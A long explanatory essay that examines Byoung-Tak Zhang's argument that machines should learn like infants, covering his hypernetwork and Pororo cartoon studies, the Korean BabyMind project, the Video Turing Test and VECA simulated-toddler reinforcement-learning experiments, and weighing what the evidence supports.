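# Byoung-Tak Zhang's program for machines that learn like children

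## The case for machines that learn like children, up to 2020

Byoung-Tak Zhang is a South Korean computer scientist who holds that a machine will reach human-level intelligence only if it learns roughly as an infant does, through a body, in stages and throughout its life. He took his doctorate at the University of Bonn in 1992, worked until 1995 at GMD, then Germany's national research center for information technology, and has taught at Seoul National University since 1997, according to the SNU Biointelligence Lab, which he runs. He held visiting posts at MIT's AI laboratory in 2003–04 and at the Princeton Neuroscience Institute in 2013–14, and in August 2019 he became director of his university's AI Institute. Jin Un-yong (2026), writing in ZDNet Korea, also describes him as the founder of a robotics company. The project most closely tied to his argument is BabyMind, a government-funded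 attempt to build AI modeled on infant development, which started in 2019, after he had begun making the argument.

For most of its history, AI has had two main traditions. In symbolic AI, programmers write facts and rules in explicit logical form, and the program derives conclusions from them. The other tradition, once usually called connectionism, uses neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple numerical units. It starts with almost no knowledge, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until inputs produce the right outputs. Much of the recent progress with neural networks has come from scaling, which means increasing model size, training data and computing power.

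Zhang belongs to a smaller camp that favors a developmental approach, which means building AI by imitating the stages of a child's mental growth. This approach usually comes with two other ideas, embodiment and lifelong learning. An embodied system learns through a real or simulated body that can sense and move. Lifelong learning means learning continuously from new experience without losing what was learned before. This is hard because a neural network that trains on a new task tends to overwrite what it learned on the last one.

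### Turing's child machine

The idea of teaching a machine as one teaches a child is nearly as old as the computer. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought might be easier than simulating an adult's. He expected that the first child machines would turn out badly and that the experimenter would keep trying others.

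Turing did not insist on a body. His machine would have no legs and perhaps no eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But at the end of the paper he suggested either starting with chess or giving a machine very good sense organs and teaching it English as one teaches a child, and he recommended trying both.

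Roboticists later took up the part that Turing had left optional. In 1993, Rodney Brooks's group at MIT began work on Cog, a humanoid torso meant to learn by interacting with people and objects. Over the following decade, developmental robotics became a field of its own. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how children learn, thought "can machines think?" was probably the wrong question. In *What a Child Can Teach a Smart Computer*, published in The Wall Street Journal, she preferred to ask whether machines can learn as well as three-year-olds.

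### Zhang's route: from sentence fragments to cartoon penguins

Zhang came to the position through models of memory. In *Hypernetworks*, Zhang (2008) argued that machines would not reach human-level intelligence without "cognitive learning", and named three principles of human memory that they should copy: continuity, compositionality and "glocality", a blend of global and local. He proposed the hypernetwork as a model. In a companion paper, *Self-Assembling Hypernetworks for Cognitive Learning of Linguistic Memory*, Zhang and Park (2008) trained a hypernetwork on roughly 290,000 sentences of dialogue from television dramas such as *Friends*, *House* and *24*.

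The program learns a sentence such as "who are you" by drawing k of its words at random, many times, and storing each draw as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of words where an ordinary network link joins two. It keeps duplicates, so the number of copies of a hyperedge records how strongly its words belong together. When the program processes the sentence again, it draws new hyperedges and copies the stored ones that match. The copy counts, once normalized, form a probability distribution over word combinations. To recall the missing word in "who ? you", the program collects every stored hyperedge with "who" before the gap and "you" after it, then picks the word that occurs there most often.

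The choice of k matters. With fragments as long as the longest sentence, the memory would be a text database and could never produce anything new. With short fragments it generalizes but loses the thread. Zhang and Park tested 700 sentences, deleting between one and four words from each. After training on the full corpus, the program restored this many correctly:

| Words per fragment | 1 word missing | 2 missing | 3 missing | 4 missing |
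|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 699 | 532 | 309 | 178 |
| 3 | 637 | 667 | 577 | 490 |
| 4 | 550 | 612 | 633 | 602 |

Zhang and Park conclude that recall tends to fall as fragments get longer, but their results show this only when a single word is missing. With three or four words missing, the longest fragments do best, presumably because a two-word fragment provides only one word of context. The test sentences came from the training corpus, so the results measure memory for old material, though the task is still not trivial because the program stores only fragments of sentences. When half the words were missing, some of the output was fluent and some was garbled, such as "Would you nice to meet you in Tuesday and".

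Like a child, the program picks up patterns from a stream of talk that nobody has labeled. But it has no body and nothing for the words to refer to.

Action entered the theory a few years later. Zhang (2013), in *Information-Theoretic Objective Functions for Lifelong Learning*, started from the complaint that conventional machine learning assumes all the data are available at the outset, whereas a lifelong learner meets examples one after another and has to keep reorganizing what it knows. He described an agent that at each moment t has a memory state m, senses a state of the world s and chooses an action a. Its belief about the right memory state, written α, updates like this:

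α(mₜ) = Σ P(sₜ | aₜ) · P(aₜ | mₜ) · P(mₜ | mₜ₋₁) · α(mₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the possible actions and earlier memories. From left to right, the first three factors stand for perception (what the agent senses, given what it did), action (what it does, given what it remembers) and prediction (how its current memory depends on its earlier memory). The last factor is the result of the previous step.

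The paper also discusses what such an agent should aim for when it receives no external rewards. One candidate is "empowerment", a measure of how much influence the agent has on its surroundings. It is zero if the outcome is the same whatever the agent does, and highest if every action leads to a different outcome. An infant who bangs a spoon to see what happens is a fair example. The framework also includes passive learners, which only observe incoming data. Predicting a time series counts as lifelong learning in Zhang's sense, so lifelong learning does not by itself require a body.

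The systems his group built in these years were passive. *Evolutionary concept learning from cartoon videos by multimodal hypernetworks* (Lee, Ha and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to children's cartoons, and the group kept working with *Pororo*, a Korean series about a small penguin and his friends. *DeepStory* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2017), which presents a later system for answering questions about the episodes, explains that children's cartoons are useful because they have simple stories, few characters and settings, and events that repeat. The whole series uses a vocabulary of about 4,000 words.

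*Automated Construction of Visual-Linguistic Knowledge via Concept Learning from Cartoon Videos*, by Ha, Kim and Zhang (2015), describes the fullest version. The program went through 183 episodes in order, totaling 1,232 minutes, and captured the picture whenever a subtitle appeared. From each pair of picture and text it made small codes, each joining two image patches to a three-word phrase. A concept is a large collection of these codes. In *Learning and Inference in Cartoon Videos using Deep Hypernetworks Concept Structure*, Zhang and Kim (2016) told their students that "Pororo" is the set of codes that involve Pororo, with words like "blue", "penguin" and "playful" among them. A layer of clusters, whose number could grow or shrink, sat above the codes, and a node for each character sat above the clusters. After every episode the program revised its weights and used the revised model as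 the starting assumption for the next.

The concept of "Pororo" grew from 986 visual and 230 word elements after 13 episodes to 12,870 and 1,031 after all 183. The concept of Tongtong, a character who first appears in episode 56, grew from nothing to 1,812 and 429, with the magic word "kurikuri" near the top of its word list. To test the model, Ha and colleagues had it write subtitles for pictures it had not trained on and counted the words that matched the real ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the best version rose from 0.158 after one episode to 0.313 after 36. A flat model without the concept layers scored higher at first, at 0.237, but reached only 0.264. This is decent evidence that the layers help as experience accumulates, though a score of 0.313 means that most of the words were still wrong.

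Ha and colleagues cite research on early childhood as their motivation, but their program's learning differed from a child's in two ways. It received the dialogue as written text and the characters' identities as part of the data, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound and work out who is who. It also had no way to act, so its learning was closest to that of a child watching television.

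By 2018 Zhang was asking for more than that. The SNU Biointelligence Lab lists a talk he gave in Tübingen on January 19 of that year, "Cognitive AI: Beyond Symbolism and Connectionism Toward Human-Level Intelligence", and the same month he published a Korean essay on the theme, *인간지능과 기계지능* (2018), or "Human Intelligence and Machine Intelligence". Cognitive AI is his name for AI that joins perception, action, memory and reasoning in one learner. The essay's references include Jean Piaget's *The Construction of Reality in the Child* and several books on the embodied mind. Zhang (2021), in *The Brain That Wouldn’t Die*, a set of lecture slides, gives the comparison with a reference to the essay:

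| | Symbolic AI | Connectionist AI | Cognitive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works from | Knowledge | Data | Feedback |
| Style | Deductive, logical | Inductive, probabilistic | Constructive, unfolding in time |
| Direction | Top-down, from thinking | Bottom-up, from perception | Interactive, from action |
| Typical system | Rules that reason | Networks that learn | Agents and robots |

Zhang had already announced his ambition to get beyond symbolism and connectionism in the title of a 2005 essay. What he proposed in their place changed from a kind of memory in 2008 to an agent that acts ten years later.

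### The argument and what its premises support

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case that Zhang and his laboratory make runs like this:

1. Infants learn quickly, from few examples and with hardly any labels.
2. They do so by acting on the world through a body and perceiving what happens.
3. Current AI lacks experience of that kind.
4. Therefore human-level AI needs such experience.

The first premise is fairly well supported. On its *BabyMind* page, SNU's Biointelligence Lab contrasts infants, who learn from sparse and noisy experience without explicit supervision, with machines that require vast labeled datasets. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, a review of infant research for computer scientists, agree that infants form useful representations quickly and from relatively few examples. The claim about machines was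 already becoming outdated in 2020, when large language models such as GPT-3 learned from unlabeled text, though from far more of it than any child hears.

The best evidence for the second premise concerns how a child's body affects what the child can learn from. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues note that a newborn sees mostly what caregivers bring into view. A crawling infant sees a lot of the floor, and a walking one can fetch distant objects and carry them to a parent. Each new motor skill changes the data, so the child gets something like a graded curriculum that nobody designed. Psychologists can now record this in detail. In *Baby Geniuses*, Oppenheimer (2026) describes Chen Yu's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, a furnished apartment with nearly 30 cameras in its ceiling and walls, where infants play wearing eye trackers.

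Zhang's own remarks in 2020 mostly concern the third premise. That December he praised AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at go, but told a symposium that it could neither see the board nor put down a stone. According to the Korean newspaper ETNews, his point was that AI so far had a brain but no body. Two months earlier, ETNews had presented BabyMind as a response to Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The paradox is that machines can beat champions at chess and go, but giving a machine the perception and movement of a one-year-old is extremely hard.

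The AlphaGo example is vivid, but it can also be used against the argument that machines need bodies. AlphaGo played better go than any human player, even though it could not see the board. It could not do physical things, and nobody disputes that a machine needs a body for those. People disagree about whether a machine also needs a body to think at a human level, and AlphaGo is no evidence that it does.

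The idea that "AI should learn like a baby" tends to combine three separate claims: that infant-like learning is a good way to build capable machines, that it needs less data than the alternatives, and that it is necessary for building such machines.

The premises do support the claim that learning like a child is a good route to machine intelligence. At least one learning process of this kind, the infant's, leads to human intelligence, and some of its features have already worked in machines. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues cite an experiment in which image-recognition networks generalized better when training began with blurred pictures, which imitate a newborn's poor eyesight.

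The claim about data is only partly supported, because learning from few labels can still involve a lot of data. A two-year-old who is awake twelve hours a day has had nearly 9,000 hours of sight, sound and touch, while the entire *Pororo* collection runs to about 20 hours. The premises also don't show that the body is what makes infants learn efficiently. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues list five factors behind infant learning: built-in constraints, input from several senses, experience that arrives in a helpful order, active exploration, and other people. A body contributes to most of these, but a programmer could supply several of them without one. Finding out which factor explains the efficiency would take experiments that vary one and hold the others fixed.

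Zhang concludes that bodily experience is necessary for human-level intelligence, but his premises do not establish this. That infants develop such intelligence through bodily experience does not show that there is no other way, so the argument needs that further premise. Someone may even agree that current neural networks fall short and still favor a different remedy. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would reach human level, the vast majority said no, but according to the University of Maryland's *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, most of them wanted to add symbolic AI.

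Whether human-level AI needs embodiment depends largely on what "human-level" means. Zhang's 2021 slides define the goal as an autonomous ability to perceive, plan, act and learn about the world continually. If human-level AI has to do everything people do, including laundry, some form of embodiment is necessary almost by definition. But if it only has to do science or write programs as well as people can, premises about infants don't establish whether it needs embodiment.

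### What evolution gives the infant

The comparison between infants and machines has a further difficulty, which follows from Zhang's own remarks. In the October 2020 interview, he explained Moravec's paradox by saying that perception and movement in humans and animals are the product of millions of years of evolution. If so, the infant's two years are only part of the learning. A good part of it happened over many generations before birth, and a machine that starts from random connections lacks that part.

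Evidence from newborns supports this. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues report that the large-scale wiring of an infant's brain already looks much like an adult's, even in networks for abilities that have yet to appear, such as speech. Newborns prefer top-heavy patterns, which soon becomes a preference for faces. They also prefer speech to other sounds, though some of this preference may come from what the fetus hears, and they seem drawn to the way living things move. Psychologists in this debate agree that infants don't start blank, but they dispute how much actual knowledge is inborn.

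This weakens the claim about data most. Saying that an infant learns from less data than a machine ignores evolution's contribution, and it is not obvious how to include it. One could equally compare a large network's pretraining to evolution, and only its later adaptation to a new task to childhood. The machine may then look much less wasteful with data.

The claim about a good route still holds if it is amended to say that whoever builds the child machine must also decide what to build in from the start. Turing recognized this in 1950. He compared the machine's initial structure to heredity and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection, and hoped that an intelligent experimenter would be quicker than natural selection. There is some evidence that a machine can learn a lot from a little built-in structure. In one study that Zaadnoordijk and colleagues describe, researchers built a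 vision program with a sensitivity to "mover" events, in which one moving patch of an image touches another and sets it in motion. With only that bias, the program, which had no body, learned from video to recognize hands and the direction of a person's gaze.

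## The BabyMind project from 2019

In 2019 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, through a research-funding agency called IITP, began funding BabyMind, an attempt to build the kind of learner that Zhang had been describing. The project's full title is "Infant-Mimic Neurocognitive Developmental Machine Learning from Interaction Experience with Real World". In *Toddler-Guidance Learning*, a study of simulated toddlers, Park, Park and colleagues (2022) acknowledge IITP grant 2019-0-01371 under the name BabyMind. They attribute 20% of their support to it and 16% to each of five other grants. The University of Birmingham also lists a BabyMind project, on computational models of how perception guides movement, which the ministry funded for 2020.

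IITP still pays for research in this area. A four-year grant that began in April 2026 partly funds learning methods that draw on neuroscience and cognitive science, according to *New research grant on Brain-Inspired AI*, a notice from the Korean laboratory BSPL. The grant has no evident connection to BabyMind.

ETNews reported that the project took the first 24 months of life as its model, but the people behind it described its goal in different ways. The SNU Biointelligence Lab wanted AI that learns from interaction as infants do. AIIS, the AI institute that Zhang directs, wanted AI that resembles the human brain. The organizers of the project's 2020 workshop hoped to solve engineering problems such as domain generalization, which is coping with conditions that differ from the training data. These goals call for different tests, because a program might cope well with new conditions without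 working like a brain.

In lecture slides from February 2021, Zhang ranked AI on six levels, from programs that people write by hand to superhuman learners, and put BabyMind at level four. A system at that level, which he called "Seed AI", revises its own objective function, the quantity that its training is meant to maximize, and then repeatedly improves itself. Level five was human-level AI, which he illustrated with Aupair, a home robot from his university. Perhaps he was thinking of how infants choose what to explore, but repeated self-improvement is a much more ambitious goal than learning what a two-year-old knows.

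### Four teams and one learner

Zhang led a group of 15 professors, mostly from Seoul National University. Their fields included robotics, computer vision, audio, wearable sensors, brain imaging, computational psychiatry and child language. He told ETNews that engineers could not complete the project alone and would need expertise in medicine, biology, psychology and music.

The professors split the work among four teams. Suppose, for example, that a one-year-old finds a whisk, shakes it and hears it rattle, and her mother laughs and says "whisk". The vision and audio team was responsible for recognizing the whisk and connecting the rattle to it. The language and emotion team, which studied how adults talk to children, would handle the word and the mother's tone. The robot behavior team handled grasping and shaking, and also worked on moving skills safely from one setting to another. The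 knowledge integration team had to combine all this into one memory, using hypergraphs, the kind of structure behind Zhang's hypernetworks of 2008.

The learner was meant to start with sensing and moving and work up to reasoning with symbols, with curiosity guiding what it tried next. In the kitchen, it would shake the whisk again because the noise surprised it, and only much later understand a sentence about whisks.

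This is a sensible way to divide the labor, but joining the parts is much of the difficulty. A vision team can make progress with a fixed collection of photographs, whereas an infant's own movements keep changing what she sees. A vision program that works well on photographs may need retraining once it has a body, and the memory it feeds may have to change as well.

The kind of body the learner would have also mattered. The Babymind Project's early website, *Building Infant-Mimic Neurocognitive AI*, announced experiments in both real and virtual environments. AIIS describes the goal as a program that works in a realistic virtual environment. Simulation is cheaper and lets researchers repeat a childhood under controlled conditions, but the learner gets only the physics and sensations that someone has programmed.

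### Fast and slow memory

One of BabyMind's core themes was a theory of memory called complementary learning systems. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed it in 1995 to explain why the brain seems to have two ways of learning. In their account, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual episodes quickly, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and extracts general knowledge from many episodes.

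The child with the whisk needs both the fast memory and the slow system. After one encounter, her fast memory holds the whole episode, including the drawer, the rattle and her mother's laugh, and the next day she may go back to the drawer. Her general knowledge has hardly changed. Over the following months she sees other whisks in other kitchens, and her brain also replays old episodes, partly during sleep. The slow system gradually learns what the episodes have in common, such as the whisk's shape and use, without keeping details such as the drawer.

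A small calculation shows why the second system has to be slow. Suppose it keeps an estimate w of how often whisks are made of metal. After each encounter x, which counts as 1 for metal and 0 for plastic, it moves the estimate by a fraction η of the distance to what it has just met:

w ← w + η(x − w)

If η is 1, the estimate becomes the latest example, and a child who sees one plastic whisk concludes that all whisks are plastic. If η is 0.05, one encounter moves the estimate only 5% of the way toward the new example, and 20 encounters of the same kind move it 64% of the way. The estimate is now stable, but a learner with no other memory would learn almost nothing from its first whisk. The fast store keeps the whole episode, and replay gives the slow system more exposures to it without more real encounters. The replay has to mix new episodes with old ones, or the new knowledge of whisks could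 overwrite the old knowledge of spoons.

Machine learning already had a simple version of this pairing of a fast store with a slow network. Programs that learn by trial and error commonly store past experiences and train on random samples of them. The simulated toddler of Park and colleagues has a store of 20,000 experiences. BabyMind had the harder task of getting the slow network to produce concepts that the rest of the learner could use for language and reasoning.

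The project seems to have had relevant expertise nearby. AIIS's *Core AI* lists a laboratory that studies memory in the hippocampus and how rats represent objects. The laboratory appears to belong to In Ah Lee, one of BabyMind's professors, although the project's page gives Lee's field as language understanding.

COGNIA, open-source software for integrating perception and memory, is the output closest to the theory. The SNU Biointelligence Lab calls it a cognitive architecture, meaning an overall design for a mind's memories and processes and how they exchange information. The lab's short description gives no test results, so COGNIA is evidence that the team worked on integration, but not that they succeeded.

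### Recordings of children and a workshop

The work most directly about child development came from Eon-Suk Ko, who studies child language at Chosun University. Ko's corpus of conversations between Korean mothers and their children is available through CHILDES, an international archive of recorded and transcribed child speech. The project also produced tools for evaluating LENA in Korean. LENA is a small recorder that a child wears for a day, with software that estimates how many words adults speak nearby and how often child and adult take turns. Its developers built it around American English, so researchers have to check its counts before relying on them in another language.

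These resources are relevant to the claim that infants need less data than machines, because comparing the two requires knowing how much talk a child hears. A corpus adds information about what that talk is like, including the repetition and exaggerated tone that adults use with babies, and a program could train on the same material.

It is less clear how much credit BabyMind deserves for the Ko corpus, the LENA evaluation and VECA, the virtual environment with a toddler-like agent. All three also appear in the *Softwares & Database* list of CNAI, a center for neuroscience-inspired AI at KAIST, a Korean science and technology university. The list also includes Ko's material on Korean infants' musical preferences and on how mothers use touch when they teach words. The ministry supports CNAI too, and the two programs evidently shared people and perhaps some of their funding.

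BabyMind's most public event was a workshop on December 11, 2020, at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Zhang opened it with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of relying on neural networks alone. The NeurIPS abstract argues that if researchers understand how a baby's mind develops, they can imitate the process and so solve problems such as the stability-plasticity dilemma, the trade-off between learning new things easily and keeping old ones. This inference is too quick, since people can know a good deal about how a brain works and still lack the means to copy it.

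The BabyMind Workshop covered a broader range of views than Zhang's own. Oliver Brock, a roboticist in Berlin, spoke on the role of embodiment, and Angelo Cangelosi of Manchester on robots that learn language. Celeste Kidd of Berkeley discussed how much people's concepts differ. Josh Tenenbaum of MIT asked what humans start with and how they learn the rest, a question about evolution that anyone comparing infants with machines has to address. One of the eight shorter talks covered internal replay, the mechanism that complementary learning systems depend on. Ko presented research finding that reading to infants helped them learn words through the way adults spoke to them.

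The accepted papers were abstracts of at most four pages, and the organizers did not count them as publications. The workshop presented BabyMind's questions to a large audience of machine-learning researchers, but it was not a venue for finished results.

### The Video Turing Test

Zhang's institute had another major project, the Video Turing Test. In Turing's original test, which comes from the same 1950 paper as the child machine, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the video version, a machine has to follow a television drama and respond to it as a human viewer would.

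This project was the older of the two. Park and colleagues acknowledge a grant labeled VTT with a number from 2017, and according to the SNU Biointelligence Lab, Zhang has directed a Video Intelligence Center since that year. The project continued his group's research on *Pororo* with harder material. If a character hides a letter in one scene and her husband searches the desk two scenes later, a viewer has to remember what each of them knows. The machine must recognize what people are doing, pick out speech from other sounds, understand everyday language and keep track of time. MIT, Stanford and the Technical University of Berlin took part.

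ETNews traced BabyMind and the Video Turing Test to the same complaint, that smart speakers lose track when someone talks for a minute or two. Zhang wanted to teach AI by imitating a child's development until it could understand dramas. BabyMind would provide the learning method, and the Video Turing Test would test the AI.

However, the exam could not have shown that learning like an infant was the right approach, because it measures only whether a machine understands a drama. A large model trained on millions of videos might pass without a body or anything like a childhood. To support Zhang's argument, a system that learns like an infant would have to pass with less data than its rivals, or do better with the same amount.

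In October 2020 the project was still at an early stage. As examples of progress, ETNews cited a method for sharpening low-resolution video and a program that designs clothes from instructions in ordinary language. Both might be useful parts, but neither shows that a machine can follow a story.

### The papers of 2019 and 2020

The SNU Biointelligence Lab lists 26 selected BabyMind papers, 13 from each of the first two years. None of the titles contains the word "infant", "baby", "child" or "development". Going by those titles, the papers divide like this:

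| Subject | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a developmental idea | 0 | |
| Machine learning close to a BabyMind theme | 14 | Learning from few labels, exploration, linking images with language, robot skills |
| Other machine learning | 7 | Adversarial attacks, separating the parts of a music recording, synthetic singing |
| Human behavior, perception and the brain | 5 | A visual illusion, anxiety and impulsiveness |

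So 21 of the 26 are about machine learning in general. Adversarial attacks, for instance, are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer, and they have little to do with how babies learn.

A generous reader could move three papers into the first row. One is about how an agent explores, which is at least related to curiosity. Another combines continuous learning with a shortage of labels, and a third compares people with neural networks on arithmetic. But a better exploration method does not in itself test a developmental idea. That would require comparing infant-like exploration with some other kind.

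The papers' author lists are a better guide to how integrated the project was than their titles. None of the 25 papers for which the lab lists every author includes more than one of BabyMind's 15 professors. Zhang is an author of seven, and Ko, who studied children, is an author of none. The project looks much more like 15 laboratories sharing a grant than four teams building one learner.

Some of the research must also have begun before the project did. Two of the papers, on exploration and on adversarial attacks, appeared at ICML 2019, whose submission deadline was in January of that year. AIIS's *Core AI* also presents the work on music separation, singing and generating faces from speech as the main papers of Kyogu Lee's audio group. Large grants commonly support work that their members already do, so a publication list is a poor guide to what the grant changed.

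The list does not prove that integration failed, though. The lab chose the papers and included none from after 2020, when the project was at most two years old. Researchers who want to combine vision, language and movement usually have to build each one first, and they publish that work separately in each field. The titles also don't show whether any team used another team's code in its system. By October 2021, Zhang and Youngki Lee, who led the work on VECA, had presented a joint paper on a simulated toddler that could see, hear and walk around a playroom.

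## Experiments on simulated toddlers, 2021 to 2026

The toddler in the playroom learned by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each step the program, called the agent, observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it can expect. A discount factor γ is set to 1 or slightly less, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

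Most of the Seoul experiments concern when to switch between sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward comes only on success, for example when the agent reaches a toy. A dense reward also gives feedback along the way, for example for each step toward the toy. With sparse rewards, an agent learns almost nothing until it happens to succeed. Dense rewards teach faster, but the agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards and neglect the goal.

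### A toddler's body and 81 tests

The playroom ran on VECA, which Kwanyoung Park, Hyunseok Oh and Youngki Lee developed. *VECA* (Park, Oh and Lee, 2021) presented a toolkit with 24 sample tasks, and a second paper by the three, also titled *VECA* (2022), turned the toolkit into a test of infant development. Lee was one of BabyMind's professors, but Zhang is not an author of either paper. The second paper acknowledges only the BabyMind grant, so the project can reasonably be credited with the test, even if CNAI contributed to the toolkit.

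The simulated child has 47 bones and two eyes. Its hearing imitates the way a head changes sound on its way to each ear, so the agent can tell where a noise comes from. Soft skin covers the bones, and each touch sensor reports

min(1, s/s_max) · e^(−λt)

where s is how far something presses the skin in, s_max is the maximum, and t is the time since contact. The second factor makes the sensation fade, as people stop noticing their socks. The toolkit can also blur the picture and drain its color to imitate a newborn's eyesight. In their tests, however, the researchers kept the picture sharp and set λ to zero, so touch never faded. The agent had a toddler's shape, but its senses did not mature.

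The tests come from the cognitive scale of Bayley-4, a standard assessment for children aged 1 to 42 months. Its 81 items include looking at an object, stirring with a spoon and understanding "one". The agent scores 2 if it has mastered a skill, 1 if the skill is emerging and 0 otherwise. VECA judges the agent's responses by fixed rules, while a human examiner judges a real child's. For instance, the agent counts as looking at an object if its head points within about 18 degrees of the object.

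Park and colleagues trained two learners for a million steps each. One used IMPALA, a standard algorithm that learns from the rewards for passing tests. The other got no such rewards and learned from curiosity, seeking out whatever it predicted badly. The learners reached the score of an average five-month-old. IMPALA improved faster at first but soon stalled little above random behavior, while the curious agent kept improving. Park and colleagues point out that children learn in the opposite order, exploring freely first and turning to goals later.

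The figure of five months probably overstates the agents' abilities. Bayley's conversion table works for babies because a baby with a given score can usually do the other things that babies of that age do, but a program's score doesn't imply that the program can do them. IMPALA ended only slightly above random behavior, so the table would presumably also give an age of some months to an agent that moved at random.

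In the 2021 experiments, Park and colleagues found that performance could fall by 97% without stereo sound, by 50% without the cues to a sound's direction, and by 20% without touch. The tasks in the later paper included chasing a squeaky ball and lifting a large block with both hands. An agent would be expected to have more trouble finding a squeaky ball without stereo hearing. The results are good evidence that the simulated senses work, but they don't show whether such senses help with anything more abstract, such as counting.

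### When help does the most good

A critical period is a window in development when a given kind of experience has an unusually large effect. Kittens with a visual deficit early in life can have permanently poor eyesight. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports a similar effect in artificial networks. A network that gets degraded input early in training stays worse, however long it trains afterward. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports the effect even in very simple networks, where it depends mainly on the number of layers and the structure of the data. So a critical period in a machine is not evidence that the machine resembles a child.

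Unlike those studies of early harm, the playroom study by Junseok Park, Zhang and colleagues looked at the timing of help. (Junseok Park, also the lead author of the later papers, is not VECA's Kwanyoung Park.) The simulated toddler had to walk to one of two toys in a square room. It gained a point for reaching the right toy and lost one for reaching the wrong toy. For the first 1, 2, 3 or 4 million frames, it had only these sparse rewards. It then trained for 2 million more with no help, with demonstrations to copy, or with a "helper reward" for turning toward the target and approaching it. The researchers ran the experiment with vision alone, and again with toys that made sounds.

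Without help, the agents failed to learn the task. Those that copied demonstrations learned to reach the right toy but not to avoid the wrong one, and it hardly mattered when the demonstrations began. Timing mattered only for the helper reward:

| Helper reward begins at | Average reward, vision only | Average reward, with hearing | Photo test, vision only | Photo test, with hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
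| 1 million frames | 0.00 | 0.046 | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| 2 million | 0.03 | 0.050 | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| 3 million | −0.01 | 0.02 | 63.3% | 64.9% |
| 4 million | −0.01 | 0.02 | 62.1% | 64.2% |

Among the agents with hearing, those that started getting help at 1 or 2 million frames did much better than the others, even though the late starters had trained for longer in total. Among those with vision alone, only the agents that started at 2 million stood out. The small number of runs is a serious weakness, because reinforcement learning can give quite different results from one run to the next. The researchers ran the helper-reward agents with hearing twice and everything else once.

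Every agent spent at least its first million frames without help, so the experiments do not show when the supposed window opens. The results for agents with hearing fit the simpler idea that earlier help is better. The results for vision-only agents hint that help can come too early, but they rest on single runs. Help from the start, which was not tested, would be the condition most like childhood, since Park and colleagues say that parents guide a child from the beginning of life.

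The paper's conclusion that helper rewards work better than demonstrations is also hard to support. A helper agent's average includes the helper's own points, which raise a perfect policy's score with vision alone from 0.028 to 0.069. The best vision-only helper agent got about 43% of the higher maximum, while the agents that copied demonstrations scored around 0.01, or about 36% of the lower one.

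For the photo test, the researchers took 30,000 pictures of ten kinds of toys, each in three colors, from a toddler's point of view. They froze the part of each network that processes images and trained new layers on top of it to identify the toys. The differences in score are small, and with hearing, the starts at 1 and 3 million tie. The test also compares only agents with the helper reward. Without a score for an untrained network, it can't show how much the agents' learning in the playroom helped with real photographs.

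*On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the next year, did include an agent that had help from the start. Zhang and Youngki Lee co-wrote it, and BabyMind paid for part of the work. Agents searched for one of four objects in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game Doom. Stage one rewarded them only for reaching the correct object. Stage two added a bonus for being near it, and stage three added a penalty for being near the wrong objects. Three groups entered stage two after 1, 2 or 3 million steps, and a fourth had the stage-three rewards throughout.

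On the middle of three difficulty levels, the four groups succeeded 57%, 78%, 0% and 0% of the time. On the hardest, the first three reached 90%, 83% and 78%, and the fourth failed. The agents given help from the start did worst, but no group had stage-two rewards from the start, and Park and colleagues credit most of the improvement to stage two. A beginner that loses points near three of the four objects may learn to keep away from objects. The results are also noisy, with three runs per setting. Agents that moved on at 3 million steps never solved the middle level but did well on the hardest, though they had more time on that level.

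### From free play to goals

The next papers from Zhang's group kept the idea of stages but no longer simulated a toddler's body. In *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained agents on sparse rewards and then switched to dense ones, to imitate how toddlers first explore freely and later pursue goals. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the experiments to mazes in *From Sparse to Dense*. Neither paper credits the BabyMind grant.

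Extra rewards are risky because they can change which behavior pays best. The group avoided this with reward shaping, using a method that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), which is higher closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal. The agent starts 4 steps away, gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 for every step. The direct route scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and a 6-step detour with one step in the wrong direction scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Shaping adds 1 for each step closer and subtracts 1 for each step away, so the direct route gains 4 and the detour gains 5 − 1 = 4. With totals of 4.6 and 4.4, the direct route is still better by 0.2, but the agent now gets feedback at every step.

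This works for any route, because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. Only the potentials at the start and the end remain, and they are the same for every route to the goal. Without the penalty for stepping back, the agent would collect 5 on the detour, which would then score higher, 5.4 to 4.6. The helper reward of 2021 does not have this form, so the guarantee does not cover it, although Park and colleagues treated it as an example of a reward that leaves the best policy unchanged.

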